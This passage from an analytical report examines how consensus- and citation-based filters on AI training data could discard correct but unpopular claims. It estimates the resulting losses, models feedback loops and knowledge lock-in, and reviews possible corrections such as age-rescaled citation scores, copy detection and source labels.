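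Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested consensus signals on a larger scale in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*. They compared 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity with the results of automated laboratory experiments. Claims from a single paper matched the direction of the experimental result 19 percent more often than expected by chance. Claims with very high support, from about seven papers on average, matched 45.5 percent more often than expected by chance, so agreement between papers was evidence of truth. In an earlier version, *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018), claims that came entirely from one tight group of collaborators were no more likely to replicate than those from a single paper, however many papers supported them.

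A filter could also weigh the strength of the evidence. According to *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), stricter thresholds for publication would raise replicability because they favour studies with more statistical power. A signal based on sample size would not depend on whether anyone liked the conclusion. However, it could not score a claim that rests on an argument or a single observation.

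### How often are heterodox claims correct?

Estimates of p vary widely, partly because people make heterodox claims with very different amounts of evidence. Estimates are low for challenges to conclusions that many lines of research support. World Economic Forum's *The 3% of scientific papers that deny climate change?* (2017) reports that climate scientists re-examined 38 peer-reviewed papers that denied human-caused global warming and found all of them flawed. Finding no sound paper among 38 would still be compatible with a true rate of sound papers of up to about 8 percent if the 38 were a random sample, but they were well-known papers instead. The re-examination also had no comparison group, and one of the researchers concedes in Skeptical Science's *Here's what happens when you try to replicate climate contrarian papers* that the same scrutiny would undoubtedly turn up some errors in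 mainstream papers. A flawed paper can also reach a correct conclusion, though the rest of the evidence makes that very unlikely here.

One estimate of how often new hypotheses in general are true comes from psychology. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran prediction markets on 44 studies and treated each final price as the chance that the study would replicate. They used that price and the study's statistical power to estimate how likely the hypothesis was to be true before anyone had tested it. The median was 8.8 percent, and the range was 0.7 to 66 percent. After one positive result, the median rose to 56 percent. A successful replication then raised it to 98 percent, and a failed one lowered it to 6.3 percent.

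The first positive result multiplied the odds by about 13. Most of these hypotheses were not heterodox, so a claim that contradicts the field probably starts with a lower probability of being true. If that probability is 2 percent, a positive result of the same strength would raise it to about 21 percent. So p could be ten times higher in a collection of experimental findings than in a collection of bare assertions, even if both contradicted the same textbooks. Selective reporting would narrow the difference, because it makes positive results easier to obtain for false hypotheses.

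The highest reversal rates come from medicine, where researchers have tested many accepted treatments in randomized trials. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 1,644 articles that tested an established practice. In 396 of them, or 24 percent, the practice was no better than an older or lesser one. Compression stockings, for example, did not prevent blood clots in the leg after a stroke. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), an earlier count by the same method, found 146 reversals in 363 such articles from one journal, or 40 percent.

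Before each of these trials, the claim that the practice did not work was in some sense unorthodox. But researchers tend to run trials of practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Later systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals. Most of the rest had inconclusive reviews or none. Counting only the confirmed reversals gives a rate of 13 percent.

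Ambitious research also succeeds fairly often, at least after experts have selected it. The European Research Council (ERC) asked independent panels to assess a sample of the projects it had funded between 2007 and 2013. *The ERC pioneering years* (ERC, 2024) reports that the panels rated 20 percent of the projects as breakthroughs and about 65 percent as high-risk. Since 83 percent of the breakthroughs came from high-risk projects, about a quarter of high-risk projects produced a breakthrough, compared with about a tenth of the others. These figures probably overstate how often risky research succeeds, because the panels already knew how each project had ended and may have been more likely to call it high-risk if it had succeeded. A project can also produce a breakthrough without confirming the idea that won the grant.

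Danchev and colleagues' data include claims that most other papers on the same drug and gene contradicted, which come closest to the definition of heterodox. These claims matched the experiments 28.9 percent less often than chance, or roughly 36 percent of the time, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no difference from chance. The 36 percent figure can't be used to estimate p elsewhere. A gene's activity can only rise or fall, so a random guess would be right half the time, but a new theory of what causes a disease can be wrong in many more ways.

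None of these samples resembles the heterodox claims on the open web, where most authors have neither run a trial nor persuaded a panel of experts. A p of 2 percent seems a reasonable middle assumption for a mixed collection of papers, preprints and web pages, but it could easily be four or five times too high or too low.

### Low, middle and high estimates

| For 10,000 heterodox claims | Low loss | Middle | High loss |
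|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| rT | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| rF | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Correct claims at the start | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct claims lost | 30 | 160 | 950 |
| Wrong claims removed | about 9,450 | 9,310 | 8,550 |
| Wrong claims removed per correct one lost | 315 | 58 | 9 |
| Correct share after filtering | 3.9% | 7.5% | 10% |

The number of correct claims lost differs about thirtyfold between the low and high cases, mostly because of p. Changing only p in the middle case, from 0.5 to 10 percent, raises the loss from 40 to 800. Changing only rT, from 40 percent down to 5, raises it from 120 to 190. The value of rF doesn't affect the loss, but it does affect what share of the remaining claims are correct. If the filter let through 20 percent of wrong claims instead of 5, that share would be 2 percent, the same as before filtering.

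However, a developer can change the filter but not p. A filter removes a fraction 1 − rT of the correct claims whatever p is, so the middle filter removes 80 percent of them whether there are 50 or 1,000.

Most of the correct claims that a citation filter dropped would be new, undisputed results that few people had read yet. About half of the published findings that SCORE tested replicated. If a filter applied a citation cutoff soon after publication and kept a fifth of 10,000 such findings, it would lose about 4,000 correct ones, 25 times as many as in the middle case.

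### How age changes the loss

These estimates give each claim a single fixed chance of passing, but a paper's citation score changes as it ages. Highly novel papers catch up with others in about the fourth year, but specialists in their own field take longer to cite them. Counting only citations from that field, Wang and colleagues found that such papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited for the first seven years. Publication in a high-impact journal did not remove the delay.

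Suppose that a citation filter keeps 20 percent of correct heterodox claims if it scores them at two years old and 70 percent if it scores them at ten. Suppose it also keeps 5 percent of wrong claims at two years and 10 percent at ten, since some of them become famous. All four rates are assumptions. Scoring at two years loses 160 of the 200 correct claims, and 7.5 percent of the claims that remain are correct. Scoring at ten years loses only 60, and 12.5 percent of those that remain are correct. But a developer who waited ten years to score anything would have no recent research in the corpus.

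Scoring everything again each year avoids that choice. The 40 claims that pass at two years enter the corpus then, another 100 enter as their citations accumulate, and only 60 are still missing after ten years. Yearly scoring thus delays the 100 late entrants instead of excluding them permanently, but the delay is still substantial. If 10,000 new heterodox claims appear every year and the late entrants take seven years on average to enter, about 700 correct claims that will eventually pass are missing at any given time.

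Re-curation works only if the developer keeps the documents that the filter rejected, rescores them and trains new models on the updated data. Earlier models will not have learned from those documents. The calculation also assumes that people keep discovering neglected work at the same rate, regardless of what models were trained on.

### Documents and beliefs

These figures count documents, but a claim can appear in more than one. If five documents state a correct claim and each has an independent 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If all five come from the same small journal, they may pass or fail together, which would keep the chance near 20 percent. A model may also learn of a claim from its critics, as with Wegener's book.

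A model's answers also depend on how much of the relevant text agrees, and on what the model can find through search or infer from other evidence. The 160 claims lost in the main case are therefore 160 missing documents. As a result, the model could answer far fewer than 160 questions wrongly, or more than 160 if other answers depend on those claims.

### What is a lost correct claim worth?

Suppose keeping one correct claim does V times as much good as keeping one wrong claim does harm. In the main case, the documents that pass contain 40 correct claims and 490 wrong ones, so they are worth keeping if V is above 490/40, or about 12. The rejected documents contain 160 correct claims and 9,310 wrong ones, so they are worth restoring if V is above 9,310/160, or about 58. The filter is therefore the best policy if V is between 12 and 58. Dropping every heterodox claim is better if V is below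 12, and keeping them all is better if V is above 58. If the filter kept correct and wrong claims at the same rate, both thresholds would be 49, and it would never be better than both of the simpler policies.

V could be high because discoveries differ enormously in value. If one of the 160 lost claims were worth 10,000 errors and each of the others only one, the average would be about 63, enough to justify keeping everything. V may also be high because wrong claims often contradict one another, which limits how much any of them affects a model, and because a user who can test an idea loses only the time and resources spent on the test.

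Correct dissent is also most valuable when the consensus against it is strongest. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) models how a scientific community comes to accept a claim as fact. In the model, the community is much less likely to accept a false claim if it publishes a larger share of negative results as belief in the claim grows. A consensus signal would have the opposite effect, because it would penalize negative results most when nearly everyone already believed the claim.

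On the other side, a correct claim helps a user only if the model or the user can pick it out. In the unfiltered collection it has 49 wrong claims around it, and a patient asking about a treatment can't run a trial to find the right one. The correct claim also remains in the journal or on the website where its author put it, so specialists can still find it. And errors vary in importance as much as discoveries do. A false claim about vaccines can cost lives. (Credibility is a poor defence against the worst of these, however. *The Lancet* published the 1998 paper that wrongly linked the MMR vaccine to autism and did not retract it until 2010, so a filter based on journal rank would have kept it for twelve years.)

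The argument for a high V is stronger when users can check the model's answers. A mathematician with a proof checker might reasonably accept hundreds of wrong suggestions for one correct idea, while someone asking whether to stop taking a medicine should not have to accept even twelve. But developers usually build products for both users on the same pre-trained model. A filter that drops documents before pre-training applies one value of V to both, so the threshold that protects the patient also removes material the mathematician could have used.

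## Can the bias reinforce itself and become permanent?

The estimates so far cover a single round of filtering. A model that learns from a mistaken literature will repeat the mistake, but if specialists later change their minds, they will write new papers and textbooks that the next model can learn from. The resulting lag can last for years, but it ends once specialists accept the new view.

Lock-in would be more serious. What people read from models affects what they write and cite, and their writing becomes training text for the next model. If each round favours the established claim strongly enough, the text may never catch up with the evidence. Researchers have shown in theory how this could happen, but there is little evidence so far that it is.

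### A threshold model

A small model shows what separates the two cases. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let x be the odds that a piece of text on some question supports the correct claim, so that x is 1/49 if 2 percent of the text does. From one generation of models to the next, the odds change as follows:

new x = e · x^g

Here e measures the effect of new evidence. If e is 2, new experiments and arguments double the odds each generation. The exponent g measures amplification. If g is 1, models and curators pass on the odds unchanged, and if g is higher, they increase the majority's share. For example, a consensus signal might weight each document by the number of documents that agree with it, raised to the power 0.2. This would turn odds of x into x · x^0.2 = x^1.2, so g would be 1.2.

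With e = 2 and g = 1, a correct claim that starts with 2 percent of the text is in the majority after six generations, because the odds against it start at 49 to 1 and six generations multiply its odds by 2⁶, or 64. It would eventually reach a majority from any starting share.

With g = 1.2, a claim's share grows only if it starts above a threshold. The odds x stay the same when x = 2x^1.2, so x^0.2 = 1/2 and x = 1/32, or a share of about 3 percent. A claim that starts at 5 percent still wins, but needs 11 generations instead of 5. A claim that starts at 2 percent falls to about 0.2 percent after ten generations, even though the evidence favours it throughout.

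In general, the threshold is at odds of e^(−1/(g − 1)). This table gives it as a share of the text:

| Push from evidence | g = 1.1 | g = 1.2 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1.1 | 28% | 38% | 45% |
| e = 2 | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |
| e = 4 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 6% |

Mild amplification hardly matters when evidence accumulates quickly, but even a claim supported by a third of the text can lose when evidence accumulates slowly.

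No decline in the model is strictly permanent, because a big enough discovery can lift a claim back over the threshold. But the longer the decline has lasted, the bigger the discovery has to be. To get back over the threshold, the claim that started at 2 percent needed its odds to rise about 1.5-fold at first and about 14-fold ten generations later.

The model also assumes that the loop affects all text equally, but some people write from their own observations and ignore the output of language models. Suppose these people produce a fraction h of the new text, in which each claim has the same share as before, and the language models' output never includes the correct claim. If the correct claim's share is small, it first shrinks to about h times its size, and then the evidence acts on it. With e = 2, the claim can't disappear as long as h is more than half.

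### Narrowing and double counting

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) contains the best-known model of the loop, which represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve with long tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 simulated people can each pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. Its distance from the true curve ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

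After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. (Peterson describes the last figure as 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.)

Most of this effect depends on what newcomers believe. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that existing public knowledge covers everything there is to know, and samples only from that. When Peterson removed the turnover, the tails still became thinner, but the problem did not grow over time. The damage was also smaller when people noticed quickly that rare knowledge had become valuable, and minimal when AI samples covered two standard deviations. The model assumes that knowledge in the tails is true, whereas most heterodox claims are probably wrong. It therefore shows how variety could disappear, but gives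 little indication of how much truth would be lost as a result.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a different mechanism, in which people count their own opinions twice. In this setup, N − 1 people each measure an unknown quantity repeatedly, with random errors, and tell a language model what they believe. The model combines their beliefs and sends everyone the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views. They then report their strengthened beliefs to the model, and the cycle repeats.

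Let λ₁ be the weight that the model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the model's. Each time an old belief passes from people to the model and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 1 or less, everyone eventually arrives at the true value. If it is more than 1, the old beliefs outweigh the new measurements, and the probability of arriving at the true value is zero. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. In simulations with a product of 0.9, beliefs approached the truth in all 15 runs, and with a product of 1.1 they settled on a false value every time.

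The condition is harder to meet in practice than in theory. As Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, so the product need not grow with the number of users. The theorem also doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up, so an error could be permanent but too small to matter.

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, which discussed four contested topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy acted as an authority that summarised everyone's views. On all four topics, opinions converged to around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the agents received no new evidence during the discussions, which corresponds to e = 1, so the simulation doesn't test whether their opinions would resist contrary facts.

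### When people stop gathering evidence

The loop could also weaken the influence of evidence itself. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which people who study a problem for themselves also add to a stock of general knowledge that everyone uses. AI advice tailored to each person's situation makes that study less worthwhile. If people cut back on study readily enough in response, there are two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate advice widens the range of starting points that lead to the outcome with none, and beyond a certain accuracy that is the only stable outcome.

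Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity has fallen on the programming site Stack Overflow, and on Wikipedia in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. However, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the collapse depends on how readily people reduce their efforts, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure. It also says the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge is increasingly hard to sustain. Acemoglu and colleagues did examine a version of their model in which AI generates some knowledge of its own, and in that version some general knowledge remains even in the bad outcome.

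People may also go back to learning for themselves when an AI answer fails them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations in which a population gained nothing on average from being able to copy an AI system until its members could relearn after a copied answer failed. People can only do this if they notice the failure. Antacids relieved the symptoms of ulcers without curing them, so a doctor who copied that treatment might never have seen a reason to look further.

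Scientific communities can stop gathering evidence even without AI. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which doctors choose between an old treatment, which works half the time, and a new one that works slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently seems better and learns from their own results and those of colleagues. Using the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so if every doctor gives up on the new treatment, they will never find out that it is better, even if it is.

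Zollman found that groups whose members all shared results with each other agreed faster but were more often wrong. In such a group, a run of bad luck with the new treatment discourages all the doctors at once. If each doctor hears from only two others, some will probably keep trying it, and their results can later persuade the rest.

Zollman's example was research on ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and attributed earlier sightings to contamination. Palmer had used a stain that shows *Helicobacter* poorly. The study was so convincing that most researchers stopped looking for stomach bacteria for more than twenty years.

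Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of parameter values and found that isolation helps only when the question is hard. Zollman had given the new treatment a success rate of 50.1 percent and had each doctor try it on 1,000 patients per round. At that rate, about 46 percent of batches have fewer than 500 successes and so make the better treatment look worse. At 52.5 percent, only about 5 percent of batches mislead in this way, and isolation no longer helped groups of ten. Larger groups also did well when fully connected. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rate, the connected group chose correctly in 99.12 percent of runs and needed 20 rounds on average, while the sparsely connected group always chose correctly but needed an average of 1,977 rounds.

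*Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* used another variant of Zollman's model and likewise found that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context. These findings therefore don't imply that scientists should generally communicate less, or that a widely used language model must mislead them by giving them all the same summary. But a new heterodox claim often has few people working on it, small samples and a modest advantage over the accepted view, and Zollman's effect was strongest under those conditions. In such cases, a shared summary that reports an early failure could end the research too soon.

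A leading scientist can have a similar influence on a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders had lived. After a death, the leader's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders who had never worked with the leader published about 8.6 percent more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the leader's collaborators formed a close group or controlled access to journals and funding.

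This suggests that an established school can discourage alternatives for as long as its leader is active, and that much of the effect is reversible. The study measured publications and citations, so it doesn't show that the outsiders were right. Developers replace language models much more often than fields lose their leaders, which should help newcomers. But a new model trained on much the same text as the old one may favor the same views, as a leader's close collaborator might.

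### Models that learn from one another

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) ran the training loop itself on a small scale. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model with about 125 million parameters. After training, the copies wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies for the next round. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

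A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it had the most text to learn from, but then deteriorated quickly. Four models had the best average over all ten rounds, while sixteen began badly and improved. With a larger, 350-million-parameter model, the single model deteriorated even more, and sixteen did best. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with original text in each round helped the single model most, but hardly changed which number of models did best.

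The experiment shows that an ecosystem that looks better at first can be worse after several rounds, so tests of one generation may miss the problem. Its implications for correct minority claims are less clear, because predicting Wikipedia text well isn't the same as being right, and human writing made up at most a tenth of the training text after the first round, far less than in a real corpus. Splitting the data also gave each model less of the bad text to train on, which could explain part of the benefit, though Hodel and West's further tests suggest not all of it. Commercial models may also be less diverse than their number suggests, since models from three companies agreed closely about which papers to cite.

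The loop can also run without retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that models' answers narrowed when they retrieved documents they had written themselves, and it notes that human authors could have the same effect. Someone writing about the best films ever made might ask ChatGPT for a list and then write the article unaided. A program that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, but the next model to search the web would find its own list, apparently confirmed by an independent writer.

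### Signs of narrowing in practice

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations that 167,062 people had through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If models influence users and then learn from them, that variety should start to fall faster when a newly trained version replaces an old one.

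On the main measure, the variety of users' messages fell at all three version changes in the data. The longer trends were inconsistent: variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, variety appeared to decline after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. People may simply have used the new versions for different tasks. Asking less varied questions also isn't the same as holding false beliefs, and Wright and colleagues found the opposite trend in models' own claims, which have become more varied.

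The largest study of scientific research is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It covered 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, and used a language model to identify 310,957 that applied AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

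The team measured the range of topics by mapping each paper to a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then comparing how widely random batches of papers were spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63 percent less widely than batches of other papers. Citations were also more concentrated among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for other papers (0 means all papers have equal citations, and 1 means a single paper has them all). Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers were working on popular problems in parallel without building on each other's results.

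These figures compare AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, so the figures don't show that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63 percent. Most of the papers also appeared before chatbots and used older methods to analyse data, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Data availability was a much better explanation than a topic's existing popularity for where scientists used AI. This reliance on data could still harm under-cited subjects that have little of it, but it is different from a preference for majority views.

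The narrowing may also coexist with originality in individual papers, because many original papers can still concentrate on a few large datasets. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel on average, both in its subjects and in how it combined earlier work, and had more citations.

### What would show that g exceeds 1

None of these studies measures amplification around the whole loop. This is difficult partly because the loop has several stages, and their exponents multiply. Suppose models turn odds of x into x^a, people who use them write text that applies an exponent b to the result, and curators apply an exponent c. Then g = a × b × c. If models square the odds (a = 2) but writers check other sources and undo much of the exaggeration (b = 0.4), g is only 0.88 even if curators slightly favor the consensus (c = 1.1). Showing that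 a model exaggerates the majority view is therefore not enough to show lock-in.

Some evidence exists for the first stage. Krestnikov's small models roughly matched the frequencies of coherent errors, which suggests that a is near 1 for factual claims, at least before a system's settings favour the most probable answer. For citations, a may be higher, since GPT-4o favoured famous papers more strongly than authors did in their reference lists. The other two stages are largely unmeasured.

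To estimate g as a whole, researchers could follow several hundred disputed claims through dated snapshots of the web. Taking logarithms turns the threshold model into a straight line:

log(new x) = log e + g · log x

The slope of the line is g. The measured slope would be too steep, because popular claims are more often right and would gain ground even without amplification. Researchers would need to compare claims that had similar evidence but different shares of the text, or use old disputes that later experiments settled.

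An experiment could avoid this problem. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials with their chatbots, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the answers people see. One group could see a minority claim in 2 percent of answers and another in 10 percent, with both groups having access to the same evidence. People would be dampening the loop if the two groups' later writing differed less than the answers they saw, and amplifying it if their writing differed more. The researchers would then have to train new models on the resulting text for several rounds, with and without credibility weights.

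Another way to distinguish a temporary lag from lock-in is to track what happens after a large trial overturns an accepted treatment. A temporary lag should shrink as new papers appear, whether or not doctors and journalists in that field rely heavily on AI. Under lock-in, the corrected view would stall or lose ground in the fields that rely on AI most, even as trials kept confirming it. This would happen mainly where the corrected view started with a small share of the text.

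## Which corrections help?

A developer who wants to remove errors without losing correct but unpopular claims could calculate credibility scores more fairly, check claims directly, or use low-scored documents in some way instead of deleting them. Each approach helps only some correct claims. Fairer citation scores mostly help recent and interdisciplinary work. A correct claim that specialists reject needs either a check that doesn't depend on their opinion or a place in the corpus despite its low score. Most of the evidence comes from search engines, surveys and benchmark tests, so it gives little indication of how many correct minority claims a language model would keep.

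### Fairer citation scores

Age bias is the easiest to remove. PageRank, the link measure that did poorly as a web filter, can also rank scientific papers. A paper's score is the share of time a reader would spend on it if they followed references from paper to paper and sometimes jumped to a random one. References lead to older papers, so the score favours them. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2016), in *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality*, calculated this score for 449,935 papers published in American Physical Society journals between 1893 and 2009. The oldest fortieth of the papers had 4.6 times their proportional share of the top 1 percent, and the newest fortieth had none.

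Their correction, rescaled PageRank, is

R = (p − μ) / σ

where p is the paper's PageRank score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of about 1,000 papers published around the same time. This applies Newman's correction for age to PageRank instead of citation counts.

The test was whether the score could identify 87 papers that the society's editors had named as milestones. On average, rescaled PageRank ranked these papers higher than citation counts did, whatever their age. It also did far better than ordinary PageRank in the first years after publication, and ordinary PageRank took 15 to 18 years to catch up. One milestone, John Pendry's 2000 paper on how negative refraction could make a perfect lens, ranked 281st by ordinary PageRank in 2009 and 12th by the rescaled version.

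This correction takes almost no extra work once a curator has citation data. But the editors chose the milestones with hindsight, so the test measures how early a score finds papers that became important, not whether it finds correct ones. Mariani and colleagues also expect the score to undervalue sleeping beauties and overvalue papers that get a brief burst of attention. The score can't distinguish between uncited papers of the same age, so Larry Romans's supergravity paper, which had no citations for ten years, would have shared the lowest score with every other uncited paper of its time.

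Comparing papers only within their own field works in the same way, and Mariani and colleagues suggest it as an extension. It protects small fields and fields where authors cite few papers. But it discards any information about the fields themselves, so the leading paper in a homeopathy journal would score as well as the leading paper in cardiology.

Counting citations from other fields separately could help with interdisciplinary work. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers became popular outside their own field but had no significant advantage within it, so some of them would score well sooner with this change. It would not have helped the karate club study, which had no audience in any field for some 30 years. Longer citation windows help more papers, but the developer has to wait for the citations to accumulate. A simple compromise is to judge a paper by other means until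 it is several years old, and only then give it a citation score.

### Discounting copies

A consensus signal goes wrong when many sources repeat one mistake. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), proposed a way to detect this repetition. It relies on questions usually having one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

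A hypothetical example shows how strong this clue is. Suppose two sources are each right 80 percent of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources work independently, both give the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004. If the second source instead copies the first 80 percent of the time, the probability of a shared right answer rises to 0.768 and that of a shared wrong answer to about 0.161. A shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while a shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

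The program isn't told in advance which answers are mistakes. It starts with a rough estimate of the correct answers, estimates which sources copy from which, reduces the weight of the probable copies, and uses the new weights to revise the answers. It repeats this until the results settle. A false rumour on a hundred websites may then count for little more than a single source. In the companion paper *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of such a rumour. They also argue that trying to make the web consistent would be a mistake, because people must be free to disagree on it.

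This correction would help a minority claim with a few independent sources against a majority claim that many sources copied from one. However, it can fail when nearly every source makes the same mistake, which is when a correct heterodox claim most needs help. The program then treats the mistake as the right answer and no longer counts the agreement as evidence of copying. It can still detect the copying if the same sources also share rarer errors on other questions. Berti-Equille and colleagues also considered it extremely challenging to find such dependence among the web's huge number of sources. Copying is easier to trace in scientific papers, because their references often show where a claim came from. In the literature on beta-amyloid in muscle disease, a curator could have counted only the papers with their own data and ignored those that merely cited them.

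Xin Luna Dong later worked on a related method at Google, described in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), which scored web sources by the accuracy of their facts instead of by their links. The program extracted 2.8 billion facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages, while allowing for its own extraction errors. An obscure site can score well under this method. If 196 of its 200 claims are right and the program wrongly counts a heterodox one as an error, the site's score drops by only half a percentage point.

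The method therefore protects an occasional dissenting claim from an otherwise accurate source. It does less for a source that writes only about its disputed theory. It can also give a source too much credit outside its area of competence. Linus Pauling, for example, was an excellent guide to chemical bonds but a poor one to vitamin C. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, identified this limit of source ratings, since the same source can be credible on one claim and not on another.

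### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority vote penalizes new knowledge that few people have heard about. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people both what they think the answer is and how they expect others to answer, then picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is a large and famous city, so 65 say yes, and they expect 80 percent of people to agree. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg. They also know that it is a common mistake, so they expect 75 percent to say yes. The average prediction is

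0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 75 ≈ 78 percent

Only 65 percent say yes, so "no" gets 35 percent instead of the predicted 22, and the rule picks "no". The rule works because the people who know the answer can also predict the mistake, while those who make the mistake don't realise how many people know better.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and artwork prices. According to MIT, it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2 percent fewer than votes weighted by people's confidence. PsyPost reports 48 percent fewer errors on the state capital questions.

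The rule could identify a correct claim that a few specialists know to be true and the rest have not come across. It is less suited to open disputes. By 1930 geologists knew that some of their colleagues accepted continental drift. If they had predicted the number of supporters accurately, neither answer would have been more popular than expected. The rule can also favour a false belief when people underestimate how common it is. If 5 percent of people believe in a worthless cure and everyone expects only 2 percent to do so, the rule selects the answer that the cure works. Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule gives the best answer under certain assumptions about how people vote, but this example violates those assumptions.

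The rule also needs authors' estimates of how many readers will agree with them, which web pages rarely include, so a developer would have to survey specialists question by question. That might be affordable for a few hundred important disputes, but not for a whole corpus.

### Checking claims directly

Checking a claim directly doesn't depend on how popular the claim is. Readily available indicators are poor substitutes, because most of them had little relation to whether a paper held up in the SCORE programme. Better checks take more work and cover only some subjects.

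| Check | Where it is available | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Mathematics and parts of computer science | Claims about the physical world |
| Rerunning the analysis | Papers with public data and code | Private data, and data that were faulty to begin with |
| Replication | Short, affordable experiments | Long medical trials, rare events and most of history |
| Forecasts | Claims that resemble ones with known results | Claims that the forecasters themselves find implausible |

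Formal proof is the most reliable of these corrections for a heterodox claim. A proof checker such as Lean produces the same result regardless of who wrote the proof or how many experts expected the opposite, as with the Lean proof that accompanied OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the author's claim. They also have to write the proof in the checker's language, although AI now does much of that work.

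Rerunning an analysis takes little work when the data are public, but it only catches mistakes in the calculation, so a false result from a biased sample will still reproduce perfectly. Replication is better evidence but takes much more work. If an unknown laboratory reports a surprising finding that is correct, replication would keep it from being suppressed, provided that somebody decides to test it.

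Researchers mostly test claims that have already attracted attention, so a filter that kept only claims that had passed a check would exclude most under-cited work for the same reason a citation filter does. Even very highly cited clinical studies often lack a suitable replication. A curator should therefore treat a passed check as a reason to keep a document and a failed check as a reason to distrust it, but should not treat an unchecked claim as a failed one.

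### Labels instead of exclusion

A developer can also keep a distrusted document and tell the model where it came from. The idea of using source names this way came from experiments on artificial data in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Models stored much less useful knowledge when seven-eighths of their training data was junk, but putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested adding a domain name to every document so that models could learn for themselves which sites are worth learning from.

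Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this with real web text. In their method, MeCo, each document begins with the domain of its web address for the first 90 percent of training. The model reads the address but doesn't have to predict it, so the loss for a document with label m is

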